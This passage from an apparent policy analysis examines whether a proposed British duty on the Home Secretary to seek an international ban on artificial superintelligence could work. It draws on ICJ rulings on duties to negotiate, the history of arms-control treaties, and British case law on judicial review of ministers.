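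In *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the International Court of Justice held that the duty to negotiate implied good faith, although the Accord did not mention it. Clause 32 doesn't mention good faith either, so this holding would help anyone who wanted a British court to treat it as implied. The court then collected the standards from earlier cases. A party obstructs negotiations if it refuses to contemplate any change of position, breaks off communication or causes delay without justification, or disregards agreed procedures. Each party must pay "reasonable regard" to the other's interests, but negotiations don't always have to be long.

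The judges set a high standard of proof, requiring Greece to show "clear and convincing evidence" of bad faith. That evidence could be circumstantial, but the failure of the talks, even after 16 years, was not enough. Politicians on both sides had made public statements that suggested they would not compromise, which worried the judges. But Greece had announced in September 2007 that it would accept "Macedonia" as part of a longer name, and Macedonia had shown some flexibility. When the United Nations mediator proposed "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)" in March 2008, Macedonia was willing to put the name to a referendum, but Greece rejected the name. The mediator thought that both sides were negotiating in earnest.

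Greece therefore failed to prove its accusation. It also lost the case, and the court declared that Greece had violated its obligation not to object to Macedonia's NATO membership (Georgievski, *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 5 December 2011*). The two countries agreed on the name "North Macedonia" in 2018, 23 years after the Accord, so a long deadlock does not prove that an agreement is impossible.

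The mediator's evidence carried weight because he had attended the talks and had no stake in the name. Under the British draft, the main evidence would be the Home Secretary's own annual report. If a neutral chair ran the talks on an ASI treaty, the chair would be a better witness for Parliament than the Home Secretary.

The judgment also shows that a court can review an attempt to reach an agreement without deciding what the agreement should say. The Accord excluded the name from the Court's jurisdiction, and the judges examined how the two governments had negotiated without saying what the country should be called. A British judge could in principle assess whether the Home Secretary had tried to obtain a ban without deciding whether a ban was wise.

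### Where the duty comes from

These requirements apply only to a government that has a duty to negotiate. Such a duty is hard to establish, as Bolivia found in 2018 when its bid for sea access through Chile failed at the World Court. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war from 1879 to 1883, according to the Oman Observer's *World court sinks Bolivia bid for sea access via Chile*, and has been trying to regain a route to the Pacific ever since.

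Chile often agreed to discuss Bolivia's access to the sea. In 1950 its foreign minister wrote that Chile was open to direct negotiations on giving Bolivia "its own sovereign access to the Pacific Ocean". The two countries came closest to a deal in 1975, when Chile offered a strip of land along its northern border in exchange for at least as much Bolivian territory. A 1929 treaty gave Peru a veto over that land, and Peru proposed that all three countries share part of it instead, which neither Chile nor Bolivia would accept. Bolivia broke off relations with Chile in 1978. Further rounds of talks ended without agreement in 1987 and 2011.

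Bolivia then asked the Court to declare that Chile was obliged to negotiate. It relied on the exchanges of notes, on Chile's statements over more than a century, and on 11 resolutions of the Organization of American States. Bolivia argued that even if none of these was enough by itself, together they created the obligation.

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice rejected, by 12 votes to 3, Bolivia's claim that Chile had to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the Pacific Ocean. The court started from the principle that states are free to enter and end negotiations. They can bind themselves to negotiate, but the terms they use, the subject and the circumstances must show that they intended to. Declaring a willingness to talk does not meet that standard, even if a state repeats the declaration for decades. Bolivia could not rely on the United Nations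 Charter either, because the Charter obliges states to settle disputes peacefully but lets them choose the method.

The Organization of American States resolutions did not oblige Chile to negotiate. They only recommended talks, and the judges did not regard Chile's joining the consensus on a few of them as consent to be bound. The League's 1927 resolution also only recommended talks, but the Permanent Court held Lithuania and Poland to it because both had accepted it. Governments that want a duty to negotiate would be wise to set it out in writing.

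States can also put a stronger obligation in writing. The judges gave the example of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Court had interpreted in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion as an obligation to achieve "a precise result".

Under the ruling, Britain did not take on a duty to negotiate a ban on ASI merely by hosting the Bletchley Park summit or co-hosting the one in Seoul, and neither did the governments that attended. This may disappoint campaigners, but it could help a Home Secretary persuade reluctant governments to meet. If officials in Washington or Beijing feared that exploratory talks would commit them to more talks, the Home Secretary could reply that the Court has rejected that idea.

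Clause 32 would provide a clear legal source for a duty to negotiate, which Bolivia lacked, but only in British law. Lithuania and Poland had both promised to negotiate, as had Greece and Macedonia. Under clause 32, only the British minister would have to try to negotiate, and foreign governments would not even have to reply.

### A test for a real attempt

A British judge who had to interpret "seek to secure" in an act of Parliament would start from the act's words and purpose, and could use these international cases only as guidance. The cases concern duties between states. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case, and the railway opinion was advisory.

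As guidance they are fairly consistent. No court has laid down a checklist, but the cases suggest five questions to ask about a government that has to seek an agreement:

- Has it opened talks on the agreement itself? Lithuania and Poland had to enter negotiations before anyone could ask how far they had pursued them.
- Has it made proposals? A government that attends meetings and offers nothing is going through the formal process that the Court found inadequate in 1969.
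- Has it considered other governments' proposals? Denmark and the Netherlands fell short here, and Macedonia's willingness to hold a referendum counted in its favour.
- Has it persisted? The Permanent Court required negotiation "as far as possible", although that need not mean for ever.
- Has it avoided defeating the aim of the talks? A government might do so by stalling, or by creating facts elsewhere that leave nothing to negotiate about.

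The cases give the least guidance on the last question. Greece made an argument of this kind about Macedonia's campaign for recognition and lost on the evidence. The judges did not say whether such a campaign could ever amount to bad faith.

### Three imagined Home Secretaries

If the British draft became law in its present form, a Home Secretary could comply with clause 33 by holding both required meetings every year, without ever tabling a proposal. For the first year, the minister could reasonably argue that it was too early for a text and that other governments wanted to talk privately first.

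The excuse would get weaker with time. After three years and six meetings, a minister with no draft, no list of possible terms and no explanation would have made little real effort. Critics could point to annual reports that listed no steps beyond the meetings, without having to show that the minister secretly opposed a ban. The minister's best defence would be that the proposals were in the restricted annex, which outsiders could not check.

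A different Home Secretary might propose a complete treaty, perhaps adapted from the draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the United States and China might both refuse it. By the reasoning of the railway opinion, the refusal would not be a breach.

The minister's next steps matter more. If American officials object to foreign inspectors in private laboratories, the minister should find out whether they would accept inspections by their own government with some outside check. If China will not join talks led by the Five Eyes, the minister could try the United Nations. A minister who presents the same text every year and rejects every amendment is in the position of Denmark and the Netherlands in 1966. It would be worse to draft a treaty designed to be refused, such as one requiring the United States to dismantle its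 datacentres before Britain or any other country did anything. That would be a sham, although critics might struggle to prove it without internal documents.

At some point further effort becomes pointless, but the cases do not establish exactly when. A minister turned down by every important government could probably pause without breaching the duty. But a new US president or a serious AI accident would be a reason to try again.

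The hardest case is a Home Secretary who thinks a ban is unobtainable and instead seeks an agreement that governments will safety-test the most advanced AI systems before release and share the results. The minister opens talks, circulates drafts, accepts amendments and keeps going for years, so nobody could complain about a lack of effort.

A minister who sought safety testing instead of the worldwide ban in clause 32 would be pursuing a different agreement. Greece made roughly this complaint about Macedonia, which it accused of redefining the purpose of their talks. The Court's ruling does not settle whether such a change breaches the duty to negotiate, because the Court found that Macedonia had also been open to other solutions.

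Much would depend on how the minister came to negotiate about testing. If the minister proposed a ban, other governments refused and one of them offered testing as an alternative, good faith would require the minister to consider the offer. Accepting it could be a sensible first step, because tests for hacking or manipulation skills would help governments monitor the precursors that clause 32 covers. The minister could also present it as the "demonstrable progress" named in the purpose clause of ControlAI's draft. The minister would be unlikely to breach the duty if the government's published negotiating objectives still named the ban and British diplomats continued to raise it.

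A minister who never proposed a ban to anyone would have a much weaker case for having met the duty, even if the resulting testing agreement were identical. The agreement's content also matters, because one that allowed companies to deploy any system that passed the tests could give them international permission to deploy ASI. The Home Secretary would then have worked hard, and in good faith towards the other governments, for a treaty that defeated the act's purpose.

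## Disarmament treaties that obliged states to keep negotiating

Since 1963, governments have repeatedly promised to keep negotiating about weapons they were not yet ready to give up. They usually make this promise in a treaty that bans something easier to agree on. Clause 32 of the British draft would place a similar duty on one government, and the record of these promises is the closest available evidence of how it might work. Governments that promised to negotiate a chemical weapons ban opened one for signature 21 years later, but those that promised to negotiate nuclear disarmament still have no such treaty after 58 years.

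### The bargain in Article VI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids its other members from acquiring any. The nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons wanted something in return when they joined the negotiations, and they got an article on peaceful nuclear technology and another on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's review of a book on the treaty by the law professor Daniel Joyner.

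Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and bring about nuclear disarmament. It also commits them to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would abolish most conventional forces too. The article's phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race. Several non-aligned governments had wanted the article to list specific steps, such as a ban on nuclear tests, but the superpowers refused.

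Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording in September 1967, called it an "imperfect obligation", as Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics* recounts. Lawyers use the term for a duty that nobody can enforce.

### Do the talks have to succeed?

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on whether a state could use them when its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote left that question undecided. The judges also addressed disarmament, which the General Assembly hadn't asked about. According to *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the United Nations' summary of the 1996 opinion, every judge, including those from all five nuclear-weapon states, found that states must "pursue in good faith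 and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

The Court reasoned that Article VI combines an obligation of conduct with an obligation of result, so states must achieve disarmament and must do so through negotiation. In the 1931 railway case, by contrast, the duty to negotiate did not include a duty to agree.

But Britain can't conclude a disarmament treaty if Russia refuses to discuss one, and it would be odd to hold Britain in breach for that. Christopher Ford, who led on the treaty for the George W. Bush administration, thinks the Court misread the article. At a Carnegie Endowment (2011) debate, he stressed that it only calls on parties to pursue negotiations and requires no specific disarmament steps. He has also pointed out that Articles I and II plainly forbid states to transfer or acquire nuclear weapons, so the drafters knew how to write a firm obligation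 when they wanted one.

On the other side, remarks from July 2026 on the website of PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, defend the Court's view that the obligation is "one of result as well as conduct". The two readings are easier to reconcile if the parties owe the result jointly and each owes its own effort. In that case, though, decades of failure could put the parties in breach as a group without giving anyone a clear case against any one of them.

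Joyner thinks the nuclear states have not even tried to negotiate disarmament. At the Carnegie debate he argued that their talks had been about arms control, which only limits arsenals. Ford's best reply is that the treaty calls for negotiations on measures "relating to" the end of the arms race, and a cap on warheads is arguably such a measure.

### The Marshall Islands go to court

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not consent to be sued.

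The International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain without ruling on Article VI. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* says that it can hear a case only if the two states already have a dispute when the applicant files, and that the respondent must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its position. In September 2013, the Marshallese foreign minister had urged nuclear states to intensify their efforts, which the judges took as encouragement. Five months later, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands accused nuclear states of failing to meet their legal obligations, but Britain was not there and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.

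The judges of the International Court of Justice split eight to eight on the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, and the president's casting vote ended it. A letter to the Foreign Office setting out the complaint would probably have met the Court's test for the existence of a dispute. The Marshall Islands could have sent one and tried again, but in February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part.

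The Marshall Islands had also sued the United States in an American court. In July 2017 a federal appeals court rejected that case, holding that American judges could not apply Article VI directly and that supervising disarmament talks was a matter for the President and Congress. British judges could apply Clause 32 directly, because it would be part of an act of Parliament, but they might still hold that supervising negotiations is not a matter for the courts.

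### What the nuclear states did

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by January 2026, a drop of 83%. The timing of this drop fits the end of the Cold War much better than it fits Article VI. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Article VI had been in force since 1970, and for its first 16 years it did not stop the superpowers from building more warheads.

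The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to about 9,745. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it instead raised the ceiling from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing the number it holds. The British government, which clause 32 would bind, has thus moved away from disarmament despite having had a duty to negotiate it for decades.

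New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to DW. PBS News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026) reported that its expiry left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and on the day New START expired he called for a "modernized" treaty instead.

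The United States wants China in any new talks. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country "will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage", because the United States and Russia should make cuts first. China has a point, since it has about 620 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each. But the duty to negotiate in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to every party, and an outright refusal to join talks is hard to reconcile with it. Shen could answer that China is ready to negotiate once the two larger powers have made cuts, but a government could use that condition to put off talks for a very long time.

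The parties review the treaty every five years or so, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on it and Iran refused. When the conference president asked the parties to agree only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

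The conference was reviewing a duty to negotiate, and the compromises made during it may be more revealing than its final failure. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators had already deleted from the draft a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START.

The rest of the treaty has worked better than Article VI. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The ban on acquiring weapons specifies exactly what each non-nuclear state may not do, and inspectors check its nuclear material, whereas Article VI has no comparably precise obligation and no inspections.

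### From Article IX to a chemical weapons ban

In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, because a chemical ban looked much harder to negotiate. Armies had used gas on a huge scale in the First World War and still kept large stocks, whereas few generals expected biological weapons to be of much use. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected that governments would lose interest in banning chemical weapons once they had banned biological ones.

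Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a compromise that committed the parties to continue negotiations in good faith on chemical weapons, "with a view to reaching early agreement". It specifies that the agreement should cover the development, production, stockpiling and destruction of these weapons, whereas Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers loosely to measures relating to disarmament.

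The duty to keep negotiating made little visible difference for the first 15 years. American and Soviet negotiators held private talks from the late 1970s until 1980, but these failed, partly because the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections. In December 1987 the United States resumed production of chemical weapons after an 18-year pause, while still taking part in talks in Geneva on banning them.

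By then the obstacles were weakening. Iraq had been using gas against Iran since 1983, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in Halabja, so the superpowers could see that poorer countries were acquiring a weapon the superpowers themselves hardly needed. The Soviet government under Gorbachev accepted short-notice inspections in 1987. Chemical companies helped negotiators work out how inspectors could visit a plant without taking its trade secrets. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush dropped two demands that had held back the talks. The United States had wanted the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and to keep 2% of its stockpile until every state capable of making such weapons had joined.

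Diplomats finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention 16 months later, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023. The convention's preamble mentions Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention, so the negotiators at least saw their work as fulfilling that article's commitment to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

### Thirty-three years to a test ban

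The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain came close to banning all nuclear tests in 1963, but they disagreed about how many inspections a year each side could demand to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The three governments then left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and in July negotiated a ban on all other tests in less than two weeks.

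In the preamble to that treaty, the parties declare that they are determined to continue negotiations towards an end to all tests. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the pledge (Centre for International Law, *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). A preamble sets out purposes and does not normally create obligations, so both pledges were weaker than Article IX.

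Testing moved underground, and the nuclear powers carried out more than a thousand further explosions. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and promised once more to keep negotiating. Three-way talks on a full ban began in 1977, lapsed in 1980, and did not resume under President Reagan. In January 1991 non-nuclear states tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a full ban by amending it. The United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and either could block it because the treaty gave each of its three original parties a veto.

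With the end of the Cold War, Moscow stopped nuclear testing, Congress halted American tests in 1992, and negotiations on a comprehensive test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994.

Non-nuclear states also had unusual bargaining power in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended and its members had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted it to last indefinitely. Members agreed to this, along with a political commitment to finish the test ban "no later than 1996". India then blocked the test-ban text at the Geneva negotiations, which required consensus, but Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

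The treaty is still nine short of the 44 ratifications it needs. The United States, China and India have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty has still had an effect. By the time of the May 2026 review conference, North Korea was the only country to have announced a nuclear test this century, although delegates were discussing the risk that the United States, Russia and China would resume testing.

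### Why did the fissile material talks never start?

The same 1995 decision called for a second treaty, to stop the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had agreed a mandate for the talks two months earlier. In the 31 years since, it has set up a negotiating committee only once, for a few weeks in 1998.

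The mandate left open whether the treaty should cover material that states already had, which is Pakistan's concern. A ban on new production would preserve India's larger stock, so since 2009 Pakistan has used the conference's consensus rule to prevent talks. Other states had raised obstacles before then. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and in 2004 the United States announced that nobody could effectively verify such a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all stopped making fissile material for weapons, but by then they already had plenty.

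A mandate authorises diplomats to negotiate, but by the standard the International Court of Justice applied to Bolivia's claim against Chile, it probably doesn't oblige any state to do so. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may cover the subject of the talks, but Pakistan, India and Israel never joined that treaty. Pakistan, which has done the most to block the talks, therefore has no treaty duty to hold them.

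### The outcomes compared

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to continue active negotiations on limiting their offensive missiles and bombers. The American delegation warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the treaty. The two countries took seven years to sign one, SALT II. The United States never ratified it, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

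The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor and required its parties to negotiate further measures to prevent an arms race there, but no further treaty resulted.

| Duty or pledge | Year | Subject | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban pledges (preambles) | 1963, repeated 1968 | An end to all nuclear tests | Treaty opened for signature in 1996, not in force | 33 from the first pledge, 28 from the second |
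| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI | 1968 | Nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race | No disarmament treaty; last American-Russian limits expired in 2026 | 58 so far |
| Seabed Treaty, Article V | 1971 | Further limits on arms on the seabed | None | 55 so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IX | 1972 | A chemical weapons ban | Convention opened for signature in 1993, in force in 1997 | 21 to signature, 25 to entry into force |
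| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XI | 1972 | Limits on American and Soviet offensive forces | SALT II signed in 1979, never in force | 7 |
| Fissile material mandate | 1995 | An end to production for weapons | No treaty, a few weeks of committee meetings | 31 so far |

A narrow aim seems to help but does not guarantee a treaty. The broadest duty, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has the worst record relative to its importance. But states have also failed to conclude a fissile material treaty or further limits on seabed weapons, both of which would be narrow. Governments had little interest in putting weapons on the seabed, so none had a reason to spend effort on a second treaty.

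Agreement on inspections was essential for banning chemical weapons, and the lack of it prevented a full nuclear test ban in 1963. But such agreement was rarely enough by itself. By the 1990s seismologists could detect much smaller explosions than in 1963, yet the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Some senators doubted that anyone could verify it, and others wanted to keep the option of testing. Governments tend to demand stronger proof that others have given up a weapon when they value that weapon themselves.

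Military value and the interests of the great powers explain more about which negotiations produced treaties than the duty to negotiate does. The superpowers gave up chemical weapons when they had better ones and feared the spread of gas to states like Iraq. They accepted a test ban after decades of tests had given them most of the data they needed, and India objected for that reason. In both cases the leading powers could see a ban as protecting their lead. Pakistan, by contrast, thinks a fissile material treaty would lock in its inferiority.

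### Did the duty make any difference?

These cases cannot show whether the promises to negotiate caused the treaties. A duty stays the same from year to year, so it can't explain why the chemical weapons talks produced a treaty in 1992 but not in 1980. Governments also negotiated the 1997 landmine ban without any treaty obliging them to. Its supporters finished it 14 months after Canada called for it, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

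A promise to negotiate could still have helped indirectly. Article IX gave governments a reason to keep chemical weapons on the Geneva agenda through the years when the superpowers weren't interested. From 1984 the negotiators kept a "rolling text", a draft treaty that they updated as they settled each point. When Bush dropped his demands in 1991, most of the convention already existed. The negotiators might have kept such a draft without Article IX, but the promise made it harder to drop the subject.

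The best evidence that pressure can work comes from 1995, when the nuclear powers wanted to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent and needed the support of states that wanted a test ban. But test ban negotiations had begun a year earlier and the Clinton administration already favoured a treaty, so the bargain probably brought the date forward more than it changed the outcome. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent, non-nuclear states could no longer use its extension as leverage, and the fissile material talks promised in the same bargain never got going.

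*A Broken Bargain?*, by the think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the obligations in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as separate rather than as parts of one deal. The order of the original exchange made this easy, because non-nuclear states renounced nuclear weapons at once and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament later. The British draft has a similar order, with the domestic ban first.

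### Banning something that does not exist yet

Artificial superintelligence would be easier to ban than nuclear weapons in one respect, because nobody has it. States would have no stockpiles to destroy, and none would have to give up a weapon its defence already depended on. Governments have banned some weapons before deploying them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had made them a standard weapon.

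But those bans required their parties to give up little, whereas limits on precursors would affect companies at once. A country with fewer chips and weaker AI models might see a freeze on AI development as a way to keep it behind, much as Pakistan sees a freeze on producing fissile material. The leading country might also object if it expected to pull further ahead.

Governments also cannot judge the military value of ASI from experience. By 1991 they knew what gas could and could not do in a war, but no war has tested their rival expectations of ASI. A disaster on the scale of Halabja might lead them to agree, but if an ASI caused it, they might not have time to negotiate.

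The long delays in the table also matter more for ASI, because a treaty concluded after a system had escaped human control might be too late to prevent the harm. A chemical weapons treaty concluded decades late could still require its parties to destroy their stocks.

States spent most of those years waiting for the major powers to want an agreement, and the final negotiations were often short. Negotiators finished the 1963 treaty in less than two weeks, and the comprehensive test ban in under three years once formal talks had begun. If the United States and China refused an agreement, a Home Secretary could use the time as the chemical weapons negotiators did, to prepare definitions, inspection rules and a draft text for when either government changed its position.

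## Whether British courts could enforce the duty

If clause 32 of the British draft became law and the Home Secretary ignored it, campaigners could ask a British judge to review the failure. The Home Secretary could not avoid the case by declining to appear, as most nuclear powers did when the Marshall Islands sued them at the International Court of Justice.

Parliament can exclude the courts from enforcing a duty. A 2015 act, which also began as a private member's bill, obliges the government to spend 0.7% of national income on overseas aid, but makes a statement to Parliament the "only means" of holding ministers to account for missing the target. When ministers cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, their opponents therefore had little basis for a legal challenge. ControlAI's draft has no such clause, so judges would probably assume that the ordinary rules of judicial review applied.

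### Acts of Parliament and the prerogative

In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house military staff. The owners asked for compensation, which an 1842 act promised to people whose land the army took. The government replied that the prerogative allowed the Crown to take property in wartime without paying. In 1920 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the owners. Once an act of Parliament covers a subject, ministers cannot use the prerogative to avoid the act's conditions.

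The *Miller* judgment on leaving the European Union also held that Acts of Parliament override the prerogative, so Parliament could legally order a minister to seek a treaty. But the judges in *Miller* only had to stop ministers from acting, whereas enforcing clause 32 would mean making a minister act. The difference mattered in a 1995 case about compensation for victims of violent crime. Parliament had passed a compensation scheme in 1988 and left the Home Secretary to choose when it would start. As Home Secretary, Michael Howard announced that he would not start it and used the prerogative to set up a cheaper one. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that he had acted unlawfully, because he could not use the prerogative to defeat a scheme still on the statute book. It did not order him to start the 1988 scheme.

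This ruling might partly fill a gap in the British draft, which places the duty on the Home Secretary alone. If the Foreign Secretary tried to sign a treaty that licensed ASI, opponents could argue that he or she was using the prerogative to defeat clause 32. They could not, however, use the ruling to make the Foreign Office help with the negotiations.

The prerogative might also let the government block the bill without winning a vote. Parliament cannot pass a bill that affects the prerogative without the King's consent, which he gives or withholds on ministers' advice. In 1999 this rule stopped a backbench bill that would have required Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq. The same could happen to this bill if the parliamentary authorities decided that clause 32 affected the treaty-making prerogative.

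### Why judges keep out of diplomacy

British judges have long been reluctant to review the making of treaties. In a 1984 case about trade unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, the House of Lords held that courts could review some uses of the royal prerogative. But Lord Roskill listed treaty-making among the subjects he thought were not justiciable, meaning unsuitable for a court to decide. Judges do not normally see diplomatic cables and cannot easily predict how another government will react. They could also do harm by criticising a minister during talks.

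The Court of Appeal showed this reluctance in 2002, when the family of Feroz Abbasi, a British man held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay, asked it to make the Foreign Secretary press the Americans about his case. The judges expressed concern about his detention but would not tell the Foreign Secretary what to say to the US government. They did accept that Abbasi could expect the Foreign Office to consider his request, and found that it had.

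An act of Parliament can give judges a firmer basis for intervening. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, had approved the money against his officials' advice, partly because he thought withdrawing Britain's offer would damage relations with Malaysia. The High Court ruled against him because the relevant act allowed aid only for promoting development, and the judges found the dam too uneconomic to qualify.

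Clause 32 falls between these two cases. Like the aid act, it states a purpose against which judges can check the minister's actions, but it does not specify how much effort the minister must make.

### The duty to negotiate for child refugees

Britain has already had a duty very like clause 32. Section 17 of the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* said that a minister "must seek to negotiate" an agreement with the EU on child refugees. The agreement would let a child seeking asylum alone in an EU country join a relative in Britain if that was in the child's best interests, and let a child alone in Britain join a relative in the EU. The EU's Dublin Regulation already allowed this, but it would stop applying to Britain after Brexit. Britain reunited only 159 children with relatives under the regulation in 2018, according to a defence of the government's policy on the website of Richard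 Drax, then a Conservative MP.

The act became law in June 2018. According to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2020), the Home Secretary wrote to the European Commission on 22 October 2019, almost 16 months later, to start negotiations. The EU was partly responsible for the delay, because it would not negotiate the details of its future relationship with Britain until Britain had left. No court appears to have ruled on whether one letter in 16 months was enough to meet the duty.

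By January 2020 the letter was being used as a reason to abolish the duty. According to text on Drax's website, it was no longer appropriate to keep the duty in law because the government had already written to the Commission. But the talks had not begun, so this argument would make sense only if section 17 had required no more than a request for them.

Boris Johnson's government had won a large majority in December, and clause 37 of its new withdrawal bill removed the duty. *Family Reunification For Unaccompanied Child Refugees*, by the Labour MP Peter Dowd, records that on 8 January the Commons voted 348 to 252 against an amendment to protect family reunion. The Lords put the duty back, the Commons took it out again, and the *European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020* became law on 23 January. The Act instead required a minister to make one statement to Parliament, within two months,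 about the government's policy on such arrangements.

The minister met that deadline with about a week to spare. The UK Government's *Statement of policy in relation to family reunion of unaccompanied children* (2020), dated 16 March, reported that British negotiators had presented their proposals to the EU in the first round of talks, on 2–5 March. They also shared a draft treaty, the *Draft UK Negotiating Document*. The EU turned the proposal down. Its chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, said the subject was outside his mandate, according to ECRE, a network of European refugee organisations. The trade deal of December 2020 included no agreement on child refugees, and the Dublin arrangements expired at the end of that year.

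The government did more to obtain the agreement after abolishing the duty than before. This is awkward for supporters of clause 32, although the timing of the talks explains much of the difference. Section 17 may also have influenced the later proposals, because the March statement took its definition of a relative from a part of the section that the 2020 act left in place.

Even the official descriptions of section 17 were inconsistent. The notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe negotiating such an agreement as "an objective" of the government, while the notes to the 2020 act call it an "obligation". Courts can consult notes like these, but they would probably have given more weight to the word "must" in the section itself.

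Clause 32 of the British draft is a little stronger, because the minister must "seek to secure" an agreement. A minister can seek to negotiate just by asking for talks, but seeking to secure an agreement suggests continuing to work towards one after talks begin. A letter like the one of October 2019 would be a poor defence after a year or two, though it would still defeat a claim that the minister had done nothing.

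### A letter written by Parliament

The Benn Act of September 2019, named after the Labour MP Hilary Benn, gave the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, much less discretion. Most MPs wanted to stop Britain leaving the EU on 31 October without an agreement, but Johnson had said he would rather be "dead in a ditch" than ask for a delay. Unless the Commons approved a deal or a no-deal exit by 19 October, the act required him to request an extension to 31 January 2020, using a letter whose text it supplied. If the EU agreed to that date, he had to accept it.

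The businessman Dale Vince, the barrister Jolyon Maugham and the Scottish National Party MP Joanna Cherry did not trust Johnson to comply, so they went to the Court of Session in Edinburgh. The government's lawyers assured the court in writing that Johnson would send the letter, and they accepted that he could not frustrate the purpose of the act. On 7 October Lord Pentland refused to make an order, because he saw no good reason to doubt those assurances. The campaigners also asked the appeal judges to let a court official sign the letter if Johnson refused. The judges postponed that decision until 21 October, two days after the deadline for sending it.

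Late on 19 October Johnson sent the letter set out in the act as an unsigned photocopy. He also sent a signed letter of his own, arguing that a further delay would harm both Britain and the EU. In a covering note, Britain's ambassador to the EU explained that the unsigned letter was the one the law required. On 21 October the judges kept the proceedings open in case Johnson failed to meet the act's remaining requirements. They never had to decide whether his own letter was lawful, because the EU agreed to the extension on 28 October and he accepted it that day.

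The act therefore secured an extension even though the Prime Minister argued against it when he requested it. Its method suited the problem because the EU needed only a request, and many of its governments wanted to avoid a no-deal exit. Parliament could not write out a whole negotiation on superintelligence in advance, but it could write the opening letter. If the British draft set out the invitation to talks, the governments that should receive it and the date for sending it, a court could easily tell whether the Home Secretary had obeyed. An unwilling minister could still send a second letter arguing against the talks, as Johnson did with the extension.

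### Duties to try and duties to report

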